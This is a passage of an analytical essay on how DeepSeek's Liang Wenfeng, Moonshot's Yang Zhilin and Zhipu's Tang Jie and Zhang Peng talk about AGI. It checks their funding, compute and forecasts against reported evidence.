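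A simple equation shows how both can be true. Let *A* be the capability of AI, and suppose that better AI speeds up research in proportion, so that d*A*/d*t* = *kA* for some constant *k*. Then *A* = *A*₀e^(*kt*), where *A*₀ is the initial capability. The curve keeps getting steeper, but it has no point where something suddenly changes. If the feedback were stronger, for example d*A*/d*t* = *kA*², then *A* would become infinite at time 1/(*kA*₀), which is a mathematical singularity. Liang's description fits the first curve, though he did not estimate how fast the process would go.

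He said that DeepSeek was short of chips more than anything else, which suggests a limit on how much AI systems that do research could speed up its work. Such a system can propose experiments and write code much faster than a person, but the experiments still need chips. If chips are the bottleneck, faster research systems will mostly add to the number of experiments waiting to run.

### What DeepSeek would not build

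Liang said that DeepSeek worked only on the "main line" of AGI, which did not include 3D or video generation. When video generation became popular, he was puzzled that people acted as if a company without it did not count as an AI company. He agreed that it was good business but saw no connection between it and the limits of intelligence. He said DeepSeek would never take up a product only because it was good business.

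World models are systems that learn to predict how an environment will change, and some researchers think that general intelligence needs them. ChinaTalk reports that Liang considers them "irrelevant" to higher intelligence, which is stronger than what he says in 华尔街见闻's Chinese text. There he postpones them, saying that they are not the most important thing *at this stage* and that other companies may judge differently.

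Liang gave multimodality less importance than in 2024, when it was one of his three bets. He now called it a component, like search. DeepSeek was working on it because products needed it, and he promised that later versions of V4 would handle images and other inputs natively. But he thought that lacking it only kept a model from doing certain tasks and did not affect the method for making models more intelligent.

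Liang put robots last for a similar reason. One investor objected that humans have had language for only about a hundred thousand years, after billions of years of evolution, and asked whether AI would eventually have to deal with the physical world. Liang agreed, because ordinary people need food, clothing and housing more than a computer. But he now treated robots as something AGI would help to build, whereas in 2024 he had thought AGI itself might require learning in the real world.

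### One-twentieth of the computing power

In one answer, Liang estimated that "we" were 12 months behind the United States, then 12 to 18, then 6 to 12, and then, "simply put", two years. He settled on a lag of one to two years with about one-twentieth of the American computing power. It isn't clear whether "we" meant DeepSeek or China, or which American company he had in mind. He called the figures a 叙事 ("narrative"), and they are best read as a rough summary.

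According to Huxiu's summary, he said DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips. He believed that the largest American models used about 800 billion parameters for each token, and the largest Chinese ones only tens of billions. American companies don't publish these numbers, so his figure for their models is a guess. He said training a model of that size would take some 50,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, not counting any for research. DeepSeek could not have afforded that even with all 50 billion yuan of its new funding.

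Liang wanted to cut the lag to six months or even three. This depended on more computing power as well as better methods, because in the same sentence he spoke of raising DeepSeek's share from one-twentieth of the American total to 几分之一, "one part in several". If "several" means three to nine, the share would have to grow roughly two to seven times. He thought DeepSeek could overtake American companies in a few chosen areas, but not across the board while they had at least ten times as many chips.

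In 2024 he had blamed the gap on a lack of originality, but now he attributed every difference he could see, including those in talent, to computing power. The two views can be reconciled, since he also argued that researchers with fewer chips run fewer experiments and so learn less. But he was now talking to investors whose money would buy chips, so it suited him to blame a shortage of them.

### Did outside money change the mission?

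In March 2025, after R1 had made DeepSeek famous, Liang was still refusing investors. *Why DeepSeek's CEO is turning down millions in funding* (Gülen, 2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that he wanted to keep control and concentrate on research. He owned 84 percent of the company at the time. Fifteen months later, DeepSeek closed the largest first funding round that any Chinese technology start-up had raised.

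Guiji Guancha Pro gives the main contributions to the round, which came to more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion):

- Liang himself, 20 billion yuan
- Tencent, 10 billion
- CATL, 5 billion
- NetEase, JD.com and IDG Capital, 3 billion each
- the state's National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, 1 billion

Liang therefore provided about 40 percent of the money. His 20 billion yuan bought only about 5 percent of the company, which was valued at roughly 400 billion yuan after the round.

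Guiji Guancha Pro writes that the round broke Liang's principle of "no fundraising, no IPO, no commercialization". That slogan is stricter than what he told Yu, since he didn't permanently rule out investors or revenue in either interview. He was already willing to take money before this round, though its size was new.

Chips were only part of the reason for the funding round. Liang said he would buy as many as he could at a reasonable price, but he doubted that DeepSeek could find enough. He said its purchasing department would have done superbly if the company managed to spend 20 billion yuan in 2026. He also valued the round because it gave employees share options worth a lot of money, which made them less likely to leave.

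The terms of the funding round protected Liang's control of DeepSeek. According to the financial portal CFi.CN, in *梁文锋不满投资人泄露内部文件，DeepSeek新一轮融资或暂停*, outside investors put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, agreed not to sell for five years and received no voting rights. They had no formal way to make DeepSeek pursue revenue instead of AGI. Liang's own investment of 20 billion yuan also suggests that he put AGI before revenue, though it was hardly a sacrifice. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, report that the round raised his estimated wealth from $16.7 billion to $36 billion.

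When an investor compared DeepSeek with Bell Labs, the research laboratory of the American telephone company AT&T, Liang replied that DeepSeek, unlike Bell Labs, needed to commercialise. "In the end we have to survive", he said in The Low Down's translation, adding that the government would not give him a cent. Taken literally, this seems to conflict with the state fund's billion yuan, but that money is an investment rather than a subsidy, and he may have meant that nobody would rescue the company. He expected a few hundred million dollars of revenue from business customers in 2026. He thought that if technical progress stopped altogether, DeepSeek could survive as a listed company by selling access to its models.

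He saw no conflict between this and AGI, partly for commercial reasons. He said AI would become such a large part of the economy that any company trying to keep most of the profit would lose to one content with less. He called this restraint a strategy that made AGI more likely. He still hoped DeepSeek would be one of many companies worth trillions in the age of AI.

DeepSeek's prices give some idea of what restraint meant in practice. Liang said the company set them so that revenue repaid the cost of the hardware in ten months. He called this about a sixfold return, which fits his estimate that Nvidia chips last five years, or six times ten months. He believed DeepSeek could double its prices and lose hardly any customers, but it had instead cut one model's price by three quarters, and staff cheered in the company chat. A listener at the meeting objected that repaying the hardware in ten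 months was too profitable, and Liang agreed that prices could go lower. The low price also helped DeepSeek compete, because anyone may run its open models and sell access to them, and Liang said other companies could not do this profitably at that price.

The money does not seem to have changed Liang's aim, since he told investors in May 2026 much the same thing he had told Yu in 2023. But the money did give him new obligations to shareholders, who would one day want to sell, and to staff, whose options would be worth more if the valuation kept rising.

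### After the leak

DeepSeek was close to signing a second funding round when the transcript spread. Fan and Li report that the company told some investors in late July that it was suspending the deal, partly because Liang was frustrated by the online reports of his remarks. DeepSeek didn't immediately answer their questions about the transcript or the suspension. In *딥시크, 창업자 발언 유출에 2차 펀딩 중단?*, a report for the Korean outlet Newsway, 한 (2026) also found no official statement. A company insider told Newsway that the information was unreliable, apparently referring to the suspension rather than the transcript.

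The talks soon resumed and were well advanced by the end of August, according to China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $7.4 Billion Funding Round at $74 Billion Valuation* (2026). Kitson's *DeepSeek raises more than €10bn in new funding round* (2026) attributes the subsequent rise in demand to the success of DeepSeek's latest model. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026) then reported that the round was complete.

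| 2026 | Amount | State of the deal | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | More than 50 billion yuan | First round closed | Guiji Guancha Pro |
| Late July | At least 10 billion yuan | Second round paused | Fan and Li |
| Late August | About 50 billion yuan | Second round near completion | China Money Network |
| Early October | More than 80 billion yuan | Second round near completion | Kitson |
| Late October | $15 billion (about 100 billion yuan) | Second round completed | TechNode |

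That summer, DeepSeek wanted about 1 gigawatt of additional computing capacity, China Money Network reports. At around 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that would run some 500,000 chips, many times what the company had in May. That many chips could narrow the gap Liang had described in May, if DeepSeek could get them. The company had also decided to raise its prices. That could still be consistent with the ten-month rule if its hardware had become more expensive, though it looks less restrained.

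In November, company registration records showed some of the new investors, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. Tencent and CATL had invested again, and the state-owned telecom operators China Mobile and China Telecom had joined them. DeepSeek had still not published any details of the round. According to earlier reports, it could file for a listing in Shanghai as soon as the end of 2026, and its shares would start trading in 2027.

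## Moonshot AI: Yang Zhilin's account of AGI

Yang Zhilin gave his fullest account of AGI in two long interviews in February 2024. Overseas Unicorn (海外独角兽), a Chinese publication about technology companies, released the first on 21 February, and ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision* translates it in full. The second, by the journalist Zhang Xiaojun, appeared in Tencent News on 29 February. Moonshot was completing a funding round of over $1 billion that month, and Li Guangmi, one of the Overseas Unicorn interviewers, runs a venture capital firm, so Yang had good reason to sound ambitious. But he also made technical arguments and forecasts with specific dates, some of which can now be compared with what happened.

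### Yang's route to Moonshot

Yang comes from Shantou, on China's southern coast, and entered Tsinghua in 2011. According to an AI-generated summary of a Caixin Global profile, he began with thermodynamics and switched to computer science after reading about a programmer in a Haruki Murakami novel. He joined the laboratory of Tang Jie, who later co-founded Zhipu and who called him the best student he had seen in years. Yang completed a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 2019. Profiles often mention his work at Google Brain and Meta, which Tech Buzz China's *YANG Zhilin (杨植麟)* (2026) lists as internships.

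Yang became known for two papers from 2019. Transformer-XL, on which he shared first authorship, let a language model take more text into account by reusing what it had computed for earlier passages. XLNet, on which he is listed first, trained a model to predict the words of a text in many different orders.

Yang told Zhang Xiaojun that he had concentrated on language models since 2017, when their main use was to help speech-recognition software choose between possible transcriptions. He came to see language modelling as the only important problem in the field. He argued that language is a projection of the world, so a model that assigns probabilities to text is partly modelling the world. At Google, from the end of 2018, he learned to look for general methods that keep improving with more computing power. He called the alternative 雕花, "decorative carving", meaning endless small refinements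 that raise a score on one dataset.

Yang was interested in language models before GPT-3, and he credits Google with teaching him to think about scale. The papers confirm that early interest but don't show that he was already aiming at AGI in 2019. He could have attributed that aim to his student self in hindsight.

His first company, Recurrent AI, raised nearly $100 million. It worked with Huawei on a Chinese language model called Pangu, and Yang also took part in BAAI's Wu Dao project. He told Zhang Xiaojun that the release of ChatGPT made him suddenly realise it had become possible to build 一个为AGI搭建的组织, "an organisation built for AGI". The Chinese text uses the English abbreviation, so the phrase can't be read in the weaker sense of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. One night in the United States he worked out the cost of computing and concluded that he had to raise at least $100 million within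 a few months. He thought he had had about a month to do so, because investors had not reacted to ChatGPT before February 2023 and by April it would have been too late. On this account, ChatGPT led Yang to found Moonshot, but it doesn't explain his interest in language models.

Five investors in Recurrent AI began arbitration in Hong Kong over the move, alleging that Yang and his co-founder Zhang Yutao had started raising money for Moonshot before getting the waivers they needed. One of the five was GSR Ventures, the firm of Allen Zhu Xiaohu, who earlier in 2024 had called believers in AGI delusional.

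Yang has linked the company's Chinese name to AGI as well as to the Pink Floyd album. He said AGI is like the dark side of the moon, mysterious and full of potential, while people usually see only the lit side. AI Proem's *Moonshot AI's Founder* quotes this from a 2024 podcast with Cao Xi, a partner at Monolith, one of Moonshot's investors. Liu (2026), who spent 100 hours inside the company for a feature in the Chinese magazine Renwu, writes that nearly every employee advised against mentioning Pink Floyd because it would sound pretentious.

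### A pile of scaling laws

Yang told Overseas Unicorn that AI is essentially a pile of scaling laws. He said scaling was the only thing that had really worked in 70 or 80 years of research. He thought alignment had a scaling law too, just as a model's initial training did, so developers could stop models from making things up if they found the right data. When Zhang Xiaojun asked how likely scaling was to ultimately fail, Yang put the probability at about zero.

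He did not think that every design deserved scaling. BERT, the most popular language model of 2019, could have grown much larger and would still never have written an article, because it wasn't general enough. He was looking for designs that were both general and scalable, and divided the technology of AGI into three layers:

1. Scaling and next-token prediction, which are the same for every company. OpenAI was ahead because it had invested in them for four or five years, but others were catching up.
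2. Two unsolved problems. One is to represent everything, including three-dimensional scenes and all the files on a hard drive, in a single form, as a computer does with 0s and 1s. The other is to keep improving when human data runs out.
3. The abilities that users notice, such as long context, image and video generation, planning, following instructions and acting as an agent.

Yang expected companies to differ most in the third layer, depending on how they solved the problems in the second, and he saw Moonshot's opportunity there. The scheme is therefore also a business argument, since a small company with fewer chips than OpenAI would have little chance of overtaking it if only the first layer mattered.

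### Unplugging the data cable

To explain the second problem, Yang compared today's AI to a black box with a power cable and a data cable that produces intelligence. Because the supply of data is limited, he said, the next generation has to work with the data cable unplugged and turn electricity alone into intelligence.

The model would do this by producing its own training material. Yang said this was already fairly easy for mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answers. He thought developers might eventually use ten times as much computation to generate data as to train on it, so that, in his phrase, inference becomes training. He also thought this would ease the energy shortage, since data can be generated in many places at once. Models at the level of a future GPT-6 and beyond would then evolve by themselves and exceed the limits of human ability. Yang described self-improvement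 two years before Liang did so to his investors.

Electricity alone is not quite enough, however, because the model also needs feedback on which of its attempts were good. A checker provides this for mathematics and code, but for a business plan or a medical diagnosis the feedback has to come from people or events, and that feedback is data. Yang admitted there was no complete solution for general problems yet.

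### Why long context came first

Moonshot decided to work on long context as soon as it was founded. When its Kimi chatbot launched in October 2023, it could take in 200,000 Chinese characters at once. Yang told Overseas Unicorn that every problem is a long-context problem, and that each advance in language model design had in essence lengthened the models' usable context.

| System | How it handles text | Context length, according to Yang |
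|---|---|---|
| word2vec | Learns what words mean from their neighbours | About 5 |
| Recurrent neural network | Reads one word after another | About 20 |
| LSTM | A recurrent network with better memory | Several dozen |
| Transformer | Compares all the words with each other | Several thousand |
| Models of early 2024 | Transformers adapted for long texts | Hundreds of thousands |

Yang thought context length followed a kind of Moore's law, provided accuracy kept up. With a context of a billion tokens, he said, "the problems we face today would no longer be problems."

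He reasoned that a large model is a new kind of computer and its context is the memory. Early computers also had very little memory. With enough context, a model could take in a person's whole hard drive, or all their past conversations with it. Developers would no longer have to fine-tune a model (retrain it for a particular user or purpose), because its conversation history would personalise it.

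The table shows a real trend, but the figures don't all measure the same thing. For word2vec, 5 is the window of neighbouring words it learned from, while the last figure is the most text a user can put in. The computation required is a bigger obstacle. A standard transformer compares every token with every other one, so a text of *n* tokens needs about *n*² comparisons. Going from 200,000 tokens to a billion makes the text 5,000 times longer and the number of comparisons 25 million times larger.

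Yang and Liang disagree about what a model lacks. In Liang's example, a new employee takes two months to get to know a company, and Liang wants a model that keeps learning after training. On the view Yang held in 2024, the model could keep its parameters fixed and read a record of everything that happened in those two months. This would work if a model could use a very long record as well as a person uses experience, but it would fail if some skills come only with practice, or if much of what the employee learns is never written down.

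### Products, investors and the cost of AGI

Overseas Unicorn asked Yang whether an AI company should tell the story of pursuing AGI or of building a super-app. He answered that the story depends on what investors think, which is a good reason to be careful with what he has told them. He said the relationship between the two aims mattered more, and that Moonshot treated both as goals in themselves rather than one as a means to the other. He wanted to combine OpenAI's idealism with the business philosophy of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

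Yang also had a technical reason to care about users. Human judgements of which answers are better are scarce, and a popular product supplies them. Midjourney, an image generator, had improved this way. For text, bigger models still helped much more than user data did, but Yang expected that to reverse eventually. He therefore thought a company that cared too little about its users might never reach AGI. A few days later, he told Zhang Xiaojun that applications were both a means to AGI and its purpose.

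Yang estimated that "true" AGI would cost tens of billions of dollars, most of which the business would have to earn along the way. Another English translation has hundreds of billions, but the lower number fits his other figures better. He put the cost of training GPT-4 at several tens of millions of dollars and thought AGI would cost 100 to 1,000 times as much. If GPT-4 cost $50 million, that would be $5 billion to $50 billion.

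### "The only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years"

Yang's best-known remark about AGI comes from the interview with Zhang Xiaojun during the funding round. Zhang said that Chinese AI companies had talked about AGI in the first half of 2023 and about making money in the second half, and asked whether Moonshot had changed too. Yang replied that of course he wanted to do AGI, and that it was the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. He immediately added that Moonshot was also working on applications.

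AI Proem quotes a milder version from the podcast, in which Yang said that AGI "could be the most valuable endeavor of the next decade". In the same podcast, he described his team as people who think nothing else is worth doing in that time. Tech Buzz China links to a copy of the Tencent interview dated 4 March 2024, so a later date for the remark may be the date of a repost.

Elsewhere in the interview, Yang said almost the same thing about other people. He said many researchers, inspired by ChatGPT, realised in March and April 2023 that this was the only thing worth doing for the next ten years, and that he could hire them then. His remark about himself therefore expresses a mood that ChatGPT had spread through the field, whatever he had thought before.

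Yang didn't define AGI in either interview. He told Zhang Xiaojun that two milestones were two or three years away: a single model for all kinds of data, and a model that improves without human data. He said that in three years there would be "some degree of AGI", and AI would do many things people do now, perhaps better. In November 2024, at the launch of a mathematics model called k0-math, he said AGI was still at an early stage.

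### Agents and a mountain without a summit

At the same launch, Yang said that thinking mattered far more to AI than interaction, because it set the upper limit of what a model could do. By the time Kimi K2 came out in July 2025, he treated interaction as central. The AI Corner's *Yang Zhilin's Agent Playbook* quotes a 90-minute interview from that period. The translation appears to be by machine, since "Claude" appears as "Cloud", so the gist is clear but the wording is unreliable. Yang compared a model that only reasons to a brain in a fish tank, cut off from the outside world. An agent searches, runs code, looks at the result and decides what to do next.

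Agents also offer a way around the difficulty with the data cable, because the results of their actions can show where the model went wrong. Moonshot began training this way on a large scale. *Kimi K2* (Bai, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained with reinforcement learning and large amounts of synthetic data on agent tasks.

Yang now called the shortage of data an objective fact and spent less time on unplugging the cable than on getting models to learn more from the same data, which he called token efficiency. Most developers trained their models with an optimiser called Adam, which adjusts a model's parameters after each batch of data. Adam treats every parameter separately, while a newer optimiser, Muon, takes account of how they depend on each other. Yang said that Muon doubled what a model learned from the same text, so that training on 30 trillion tokens was as effective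 as training on 60 trillion with Adam. If error falls with the amount of data *D* as *D*^(−β), for some positive number β, Muon reduces it to (2*D*)^(−β).

He presented the new account in talks in 2026. In January he spoke at AGI-Next, a conference that Tsinghua and Zhipu hosted in Beijing. According to the summary in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), he named token efficiency and long context as the two routes to better agents and ended with a remark on fear and progress. He said that K2 could carry out 200 to 300 steps with tools. He also presented Kimi Linear, a design meant to avoid the *n*² comparisons, which he said was 6 to 10 times faster than full attention and did better on long tasks. GMT8 Press' *Yang Zhilin disclosed Kimi's technical route at GTC* (2026) describes his March talk at Nvidia's GTC conference, where he added groups of agents that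 work together as a third route.

A week later he told the Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing that building large models "本质上是把更多的能源转化成智能" ("is essentially turning more energy into intelligence") (quoted in Li, 2026, *2026中关村论坛|杨植麟*). The line recalls the earlier image of a black box with a power cable, but Yang now stressed how efficiently the conversion works.

Li's headline describes Yang as offering the world a "Chinese solution", and China Daily's *Moonshot AI founder talks about future plans as Musk praises work* reports him saying that Chinese firms increasingly see themselves as drivers of structural change. In 2024 he had rejected the label "China's OpenAI", saying that Moonshot didn't want to be China's anything and that AGI would be global. The two pieces are weak evidence that he had changed his mind, because the headline is the outlet's wording and both come from a state-backed forum.

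A clearer change is that he stopped describing AGI as something with a date. According to The AI Corner, he said AGI "may be a direction" and that nobody would reach it overnight in a single step. He said models already beat 99 percent of people at competition mathematics and programming, but economies take much longer to change, as they did after the steam engine. In 2024 he had told Zhang Xiaojun that running Moonshot was like driving towards a range of snowy mountains without knowing what was inside. Now he said the mountain might have no end, and that he hoped it didn't.

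Yang was reading *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) by the British physicist David Deutsch, and he repeated its two maxims, that problems are inevitable and that problems can be solved. Deutsch argues that most societies before the scientific revolution hardly changed because they had no good way of improving their explanations, which science then provided. He thinks that each solution raises new problems and that this process can continue without limit. Yang applied this idea to his own work, expecting that overcoming the current limits of reinforcement learning would reveal new ones.

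The book fits Yang's optimism better than it fits his engineering. In it, Deutsch also argues that nobody will program a thinking machine until someone explains how human creativity works, and scaling laws don't explain that. Yang had been working on language models for about eight years, so the book can't be where his aim came from. It gave him a way of talking about AGI after his milestones had turned out to be less final than they seemed in 2024. It also made the aim harder to test, because a company can't be late if it has set a direction but no endpoint.

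### What became of the forecasts

Yang told Overseas Unicorn that he was quite confident of reaching a model trained with 10^26 operations within a year, so by February 2025. He put the best models of the time at 10^25 to 10^26. If he meant Moonshot, as the wording suggests, he was wrong. Moonshot says that K2 uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token and that it trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per active parameter per token, which gives:

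6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.55 × 10^13) ≈ 3 × 10^24

That is about 3 percent of the forecast, five months after the deadline. The figure excludes reinforcement learning, which would have to have used more than thirty times as much computation to make up the difference. Kimi K3 has nearly three times as many parameters as K2, but that alone doesn't show how much computation went into it. K2 was still among the best open-weight models of its day, which supports Yang's later emphasis on efficiency more than his forecast of raw scale.

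His prediction about data was more accurate. He had said that in 2025 and 2026 most of a model's computation might happen on data it had generated itself. By mid-2025 he was describing a shift of computing power from pre-training on human text to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. He was right about the direction, but it is impossible to say whether such data accounts for more than half of the computation without figures for each stage.

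Synthetic data can also come from a different model than the one that learns from it. In distillation, developers train one model on the answers of a stronger one. Fortune (2026) cites Anthropic's complaint, in a dispute over the practice, that competitors can use it to acquire abilities quickly and cheaply. A model trained this way still depends on outside data, which comes from another company's model.

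Yang told Zhang Xiaojun that open models were behind closed ones and would probably stay behind, and that it would be unreasonable for a company with a leading model to give it away. But seventeen months later, Moonshot released K2 with open weights.

### Kimi, open weights and the listing

For its first two years Moonshot put much of its effort into winning users. In early 2024 it raised Kimi's input limit to 2 million characters, and the chatbot became widely known in China. Liu reports that advertising came to cost tens of millions of yuan a month. Kimi had 36 million monthly users by November 2024, when Yang said the company's most important task was retaining them. This was an odd priority given his view that AGI is the only meaningful thing to do, but he argued that retention rises with the quality of the technology.

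DeepSeek's R1 ended this phase in January 2025. Liu describes a marketing meeting the previous Christmas Eve that lasted until about four in the morning, about a New Year campaign that soon became irrelevant. After R1 came out, the company cut its advertising, abandoned its K1 model and concentrated on K2. An engineer told Liu that DeepSeek had, in a way, saved them by showing that a little-known Chinese company could earn respect around the world with a good enough model.

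The shift brought Moonshot closer to its stated mission, but it is weak evidence that the company gave up commercial gain for it. Caixin Global writes that investors had lost interest in user growth and wanted frontier models again. Moonshot was also struggling against faster-growing competitors, so a purely commercial manager might have made the same decision. Yang had been moving that way before R1. He said he had decided in early 2024 to concentrate on a single product, and one of the first things he told a job candidate in January 2025 was that reinforcement learning was the future.

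His reasons for releasing open weights are also mixed. In the 2024 podcast he worried that a few people might control AI, and AI Proem reports that he saw open models as a safeguard. But he had told Zhang Xiaojun that laggards were the ones who gave their models away, and Moonshot was behind when it gave away its own. Openness has since been good for business. Fortune reports that Anysphere, the American maker of the coding tool Cursor, acknowledged building one of its main products on Kimi K2.5. Sacra's *Moonshot AI* estimates that the company's annualised revenue rose from $300 million in June 2026 to $1 billion in August, after K3 came out.

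The planned Hong Kong listing fits what Yang said in 2024, when he expected AGI to cost more than investors alone would pay. It will also give him shareholders who can sell whenever they are disappointed, whereas DeepSeek's first outside investors agreed to wait five years. According to Caixin Global, Yang owns about 51.8 percent of Moonshot's Chinese entity, which should help him resist pressure from shareholders. As a student, he played drums and wrote songs for a rock band, and in his 2014 song "Daydream" his company goes public and he buys a Lamborghini.

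## Zhipu: from a Tsinghua laboratory to Tang Jie's 2026 letter

Tang Jie and Zhang Peng both trace Zhipu's AGI aim to its founding in 2019, a year before GPT-3. If they are right, Zhipu is the best evidence of an AGI aim that did not come from OpenAI's success. But some of what they have said about the early years suggests that the aim came later.

### AMiner and knowledge graphs

Tang has worked at Tsinghua since 2006. At AGI-Next, the January 2026 conference where Yang also spoke, he said he had really done only two things in those 20 years. One was AMiner, a search system for academic papers and the people who write them, and the other was large language models. He later wrote that AMiner began on a single desktop computer and that he wanted to use it to show how academic disciplines develop.

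His laboratory also worked on knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things, such as between a researcher and a paper they wrote, or between that paper and an older one it cites. A program can follow these links to find the leading experts on a disease. But someone first has to put the facts into this form, and a program can't use the graph to answer a question about a relation it doesn't contain. A language model learns from ordinary text and can attempt questions that nobody prepared it for.

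According to Turing Post's 2024 profile *Zhipu AI*, Tang and his fellow professor Li Juanzi first focused the company on knowledge graphs for research and innovation. They had no clear business model and struggled to find investors. The body that runs Beijing's Zhongguancun Science Park gave them a rent-free office for three months. The company began developing large models in 2020, alongside its older business, and raised nearly $15 million in September 2021.

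The company's name also fits its first business better than it fits AGI. The 谱 in 智谱 (Zhipu) is the last character of 知识图谱, "knowledge graph", and for years the company's English name was Knowledge Atlas Technology.

### When the aim appeared

Zhipu's slogan is 让机器像人一样思考, "make machines think like humans". In the January talk, which ChinaTalk translates, Tang said that he and his colleagues began asking in 2019 whether machines could think even a little like people. In a letter six months later, he connected the slogan with 2021 and 2022, when, he said, most people considered it as crazy as a plan to land on the moon. Both accounts could be true if the idea came first and the large investment later. But Tang gave both from memory in 2026, so a company document from 2019 would be much better evidence.

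Zhang goes further than Tang. In a 2026 conversation with Fang Sanwen, the founder of the investment site Xueqiu, published in translation by Geopolitechs as *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*, he said that AGI had been Zhipu's goal "from the first day". But he also said that the company still concentrated on academic applications in the period after its founding. He said GPT-3 made his team take notice of large language models in 2020, and that they saw it as a possible turning point.

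Tang dates the change of direction earlier. He said his laboratory was doing well internationally in knowledge graphs in 2019 but firmly paused that work, and everyone moved to large models. The laboratory may have moved before the company did, or Tang may have the date wrong by a year. The date matters because a change in 2020 may have been a response to GPT-3, which had not yet been released in 2019.

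Zhipu's internal use of "AGI" is easier to date after ChatGPT than before it. In Turing Post's 2024 profile, Zhang quotes an internal saying that any money the company raises or makes "will be a hindrance on our road to AGI". Tang's wording in January 2026 suggests that AGI was not his plan all along. He said that a 2008 conversation about coffee with the computer scientist Yang Qiang had taught him to work on one thing with an addict's persistence, and that this time he "happened to encounter AGI".

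The slogan also sets a lower goal than AGI, since a machine could think a little like a person and still fall far short of human ability. Even if Tang remembers 2019 exactly, his account shows that a Chinese laboratory already wanted to imitate human thought before GPT-3, but not that it planned to match human ability.

### GLM-130B

Tang's main evidence that he wasn't following ChatGPT is GLM-130B, a language model that Tsinghua and Zhipu released in August 2022, before ChatGPT came out. It works in English and Chinese and has 130 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. GLM stands for General Language Model. The model learns by filling in missing stretches of text word by word, using the text on both sides of each gap, whereas a GPT model uses only the text that comes before.

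Tang wrote in his letter that the company shifted resources to bet on a model of this size a year and a half before ChatGPT became popular. The model was released only about four months before ChatGPT, so he may be counting from the first decisions in 2021.

GPT-3 was probably at least part of the reason for building GLM-130B, though ChatGPT can't have been. Zhang told Fang that his team had never got satisfying results from the older way of processing language, in which a series of programs identified a sentence's structure, nouns and verbs before working out its meaning. GPT-3 answered without these steps, often much better. Zhang also said that the technology "did not originate with us, but we caught up quickly".

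The model therefore shows that Tang and his colleagues believed in large language models while most investors still ignored them, but not that they wanted AGI. A company that only wanted better search or customer service would also have had reason to build such a model, though perhaps not to take so large a risk so early.

### Zhang Peng's modest AGI

Zhang thinks AGI is achievable as long as people define it sensibly. He told Fang that the term has no authoritative definition, but that under one common definition, AI counts as AGI once it reaches the average human level across a range of abilities. This treats intelligence as behaviour, as the mathematician Alan Turing did in 1950 when he proposed judging a machine by its conversation. A company that accepts such a definition can work backwards from the abilities it wants to the technology it needs.

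Zhang said Zhipu also has its own definition of AGI. He didn't state it, but he described a five-level path, different from OpenAI's: compressing knowledge, reasoning, self-learning, rudimentary consciousness and full consciousness. He placed current models around the middle of the third level and didn't say which level counts as AGI. If average human performance is enough, a machine could qualify without being conscious.

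Zhang's forecasts became more cautious over time. Turing Post reported in 2024 that he was sure Zhipu would match GPT-4 by the end of the year and be very close to AGI. In September 2025, a week after OpenAI's Sam Altman predicted superintelligence by the end of the decade, reporters asked Zhang about that timeline. According to Reuters, he said that exceeding human intelligence by 2030 might mean surpassing people in one or several respects while falling far short in many others.

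TIME's *Zhang Peng* (2026) quotes a podcast from before the stock market listing, in which Zhang called AGI a marathon. When the interviewer made him choose between achieving AGI and making a lot of profit, he said he wouldn't have to think about it. The choice was hypothetical, and he doesn't usually describe the two goals as conflicting. He told Fang that American companies go straight for the frontier, while China's approach is to "keep laying eggs along the way", turning each technical advance into something useful. He said Zhipu should pursue the AGI ideal and take whatever form the market needs.

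Zhang's colleagues don't all mean the same thing by AGI. Zixuan Li, Zhipu's head of global partnerships, said in a December 2025 interview, AI Proem's *Z.ai/ Zhipu*, that the company was chasing "AGI, or the IQ". He meant models that can solve very hard math problems, which is only one part of what an average person or an employee can do.

### Tang's talk two days after the listing

Zhipu listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, raising $558 million, and Tang spoke at AGI-Next two days later. He said it was probably true that "our gap" with American models "might still be widening", although some people were excited by Chinese open-weight models and thought they had overtaken American ones. His reason was that most American models are closed, while Chinese developers were competing among open ones. This is some of the most credible evidence about Tang, because the founder of a newly listed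 company had good commercial reasons to say the opposite, though he may have wanted to prepare shareholders for heavy spending.

The talk contains the technical side of his view of AGI. He compared the history of language models to a child's education, in which memorising comes first and reasoning later. He thought models still lacked three human abilities:

- combining sight, sound and touch into a single perception
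- remembering and continuing to learn
- reflecting on themselves, which might one day include self-awareness

Like Liang, he considered continual learning an unsolved problem. People have short-term, working and long-term memory, and he added an unusual fourth level, what humanity writes down. He said that if his own knowledge couldn't be recorded on Wikipedia, it would be gone in a hundred years and wouldn't seem to count as knowledge. On this view, a model has to learn what is worth keeping for everyone as well as what happened to one user.

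Tang was "somewhat supportive" of the idea that models could become self-aware. He thought superintelligence might come from combining three things computers already do well: storing and calculating, programming, and searching. He said only that the result might exceed people in certain areas. He hoped that new designs and better memory might make machines a little stronger than humans in 2026.

### The letter of July 2026

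By the summer, Tang was writing much more boldly. In his letter of 11 July, 巨浪已来 ("The Giant Wave Has Arrived"), he calls AGI the company's destination and everything short of it scenery along the way. The letter ends with 不登顶，就是失败, which The Standard translates as "Anything short of the summit is failure." Chinese media called it an internal letter, but the text that 华尔街见闻 published also addresses "partners who care about the future of AI", so Tang clearly expected outsiders to read it.

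In June, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 came second in a ranking of models for building websites, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, as Feng (2026) reports in *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release*. Tang had less reason than six months earlier to be modest about the gap with the United States, though he was also addressing employees and shareholders rather than other researchers.

In the letter, Tang describes AGI as the sum of human wisdom and proposes to test it by whether it can create knowledge on the level of relativity. Hardly any human could pass this test, so it is far more demanding than Zhang's standard of the average human. Tang's description and his test also set different standards. A system could hold everything people know and never discover anything, and Einstein made his discoveries without knowing most of what other people knew.

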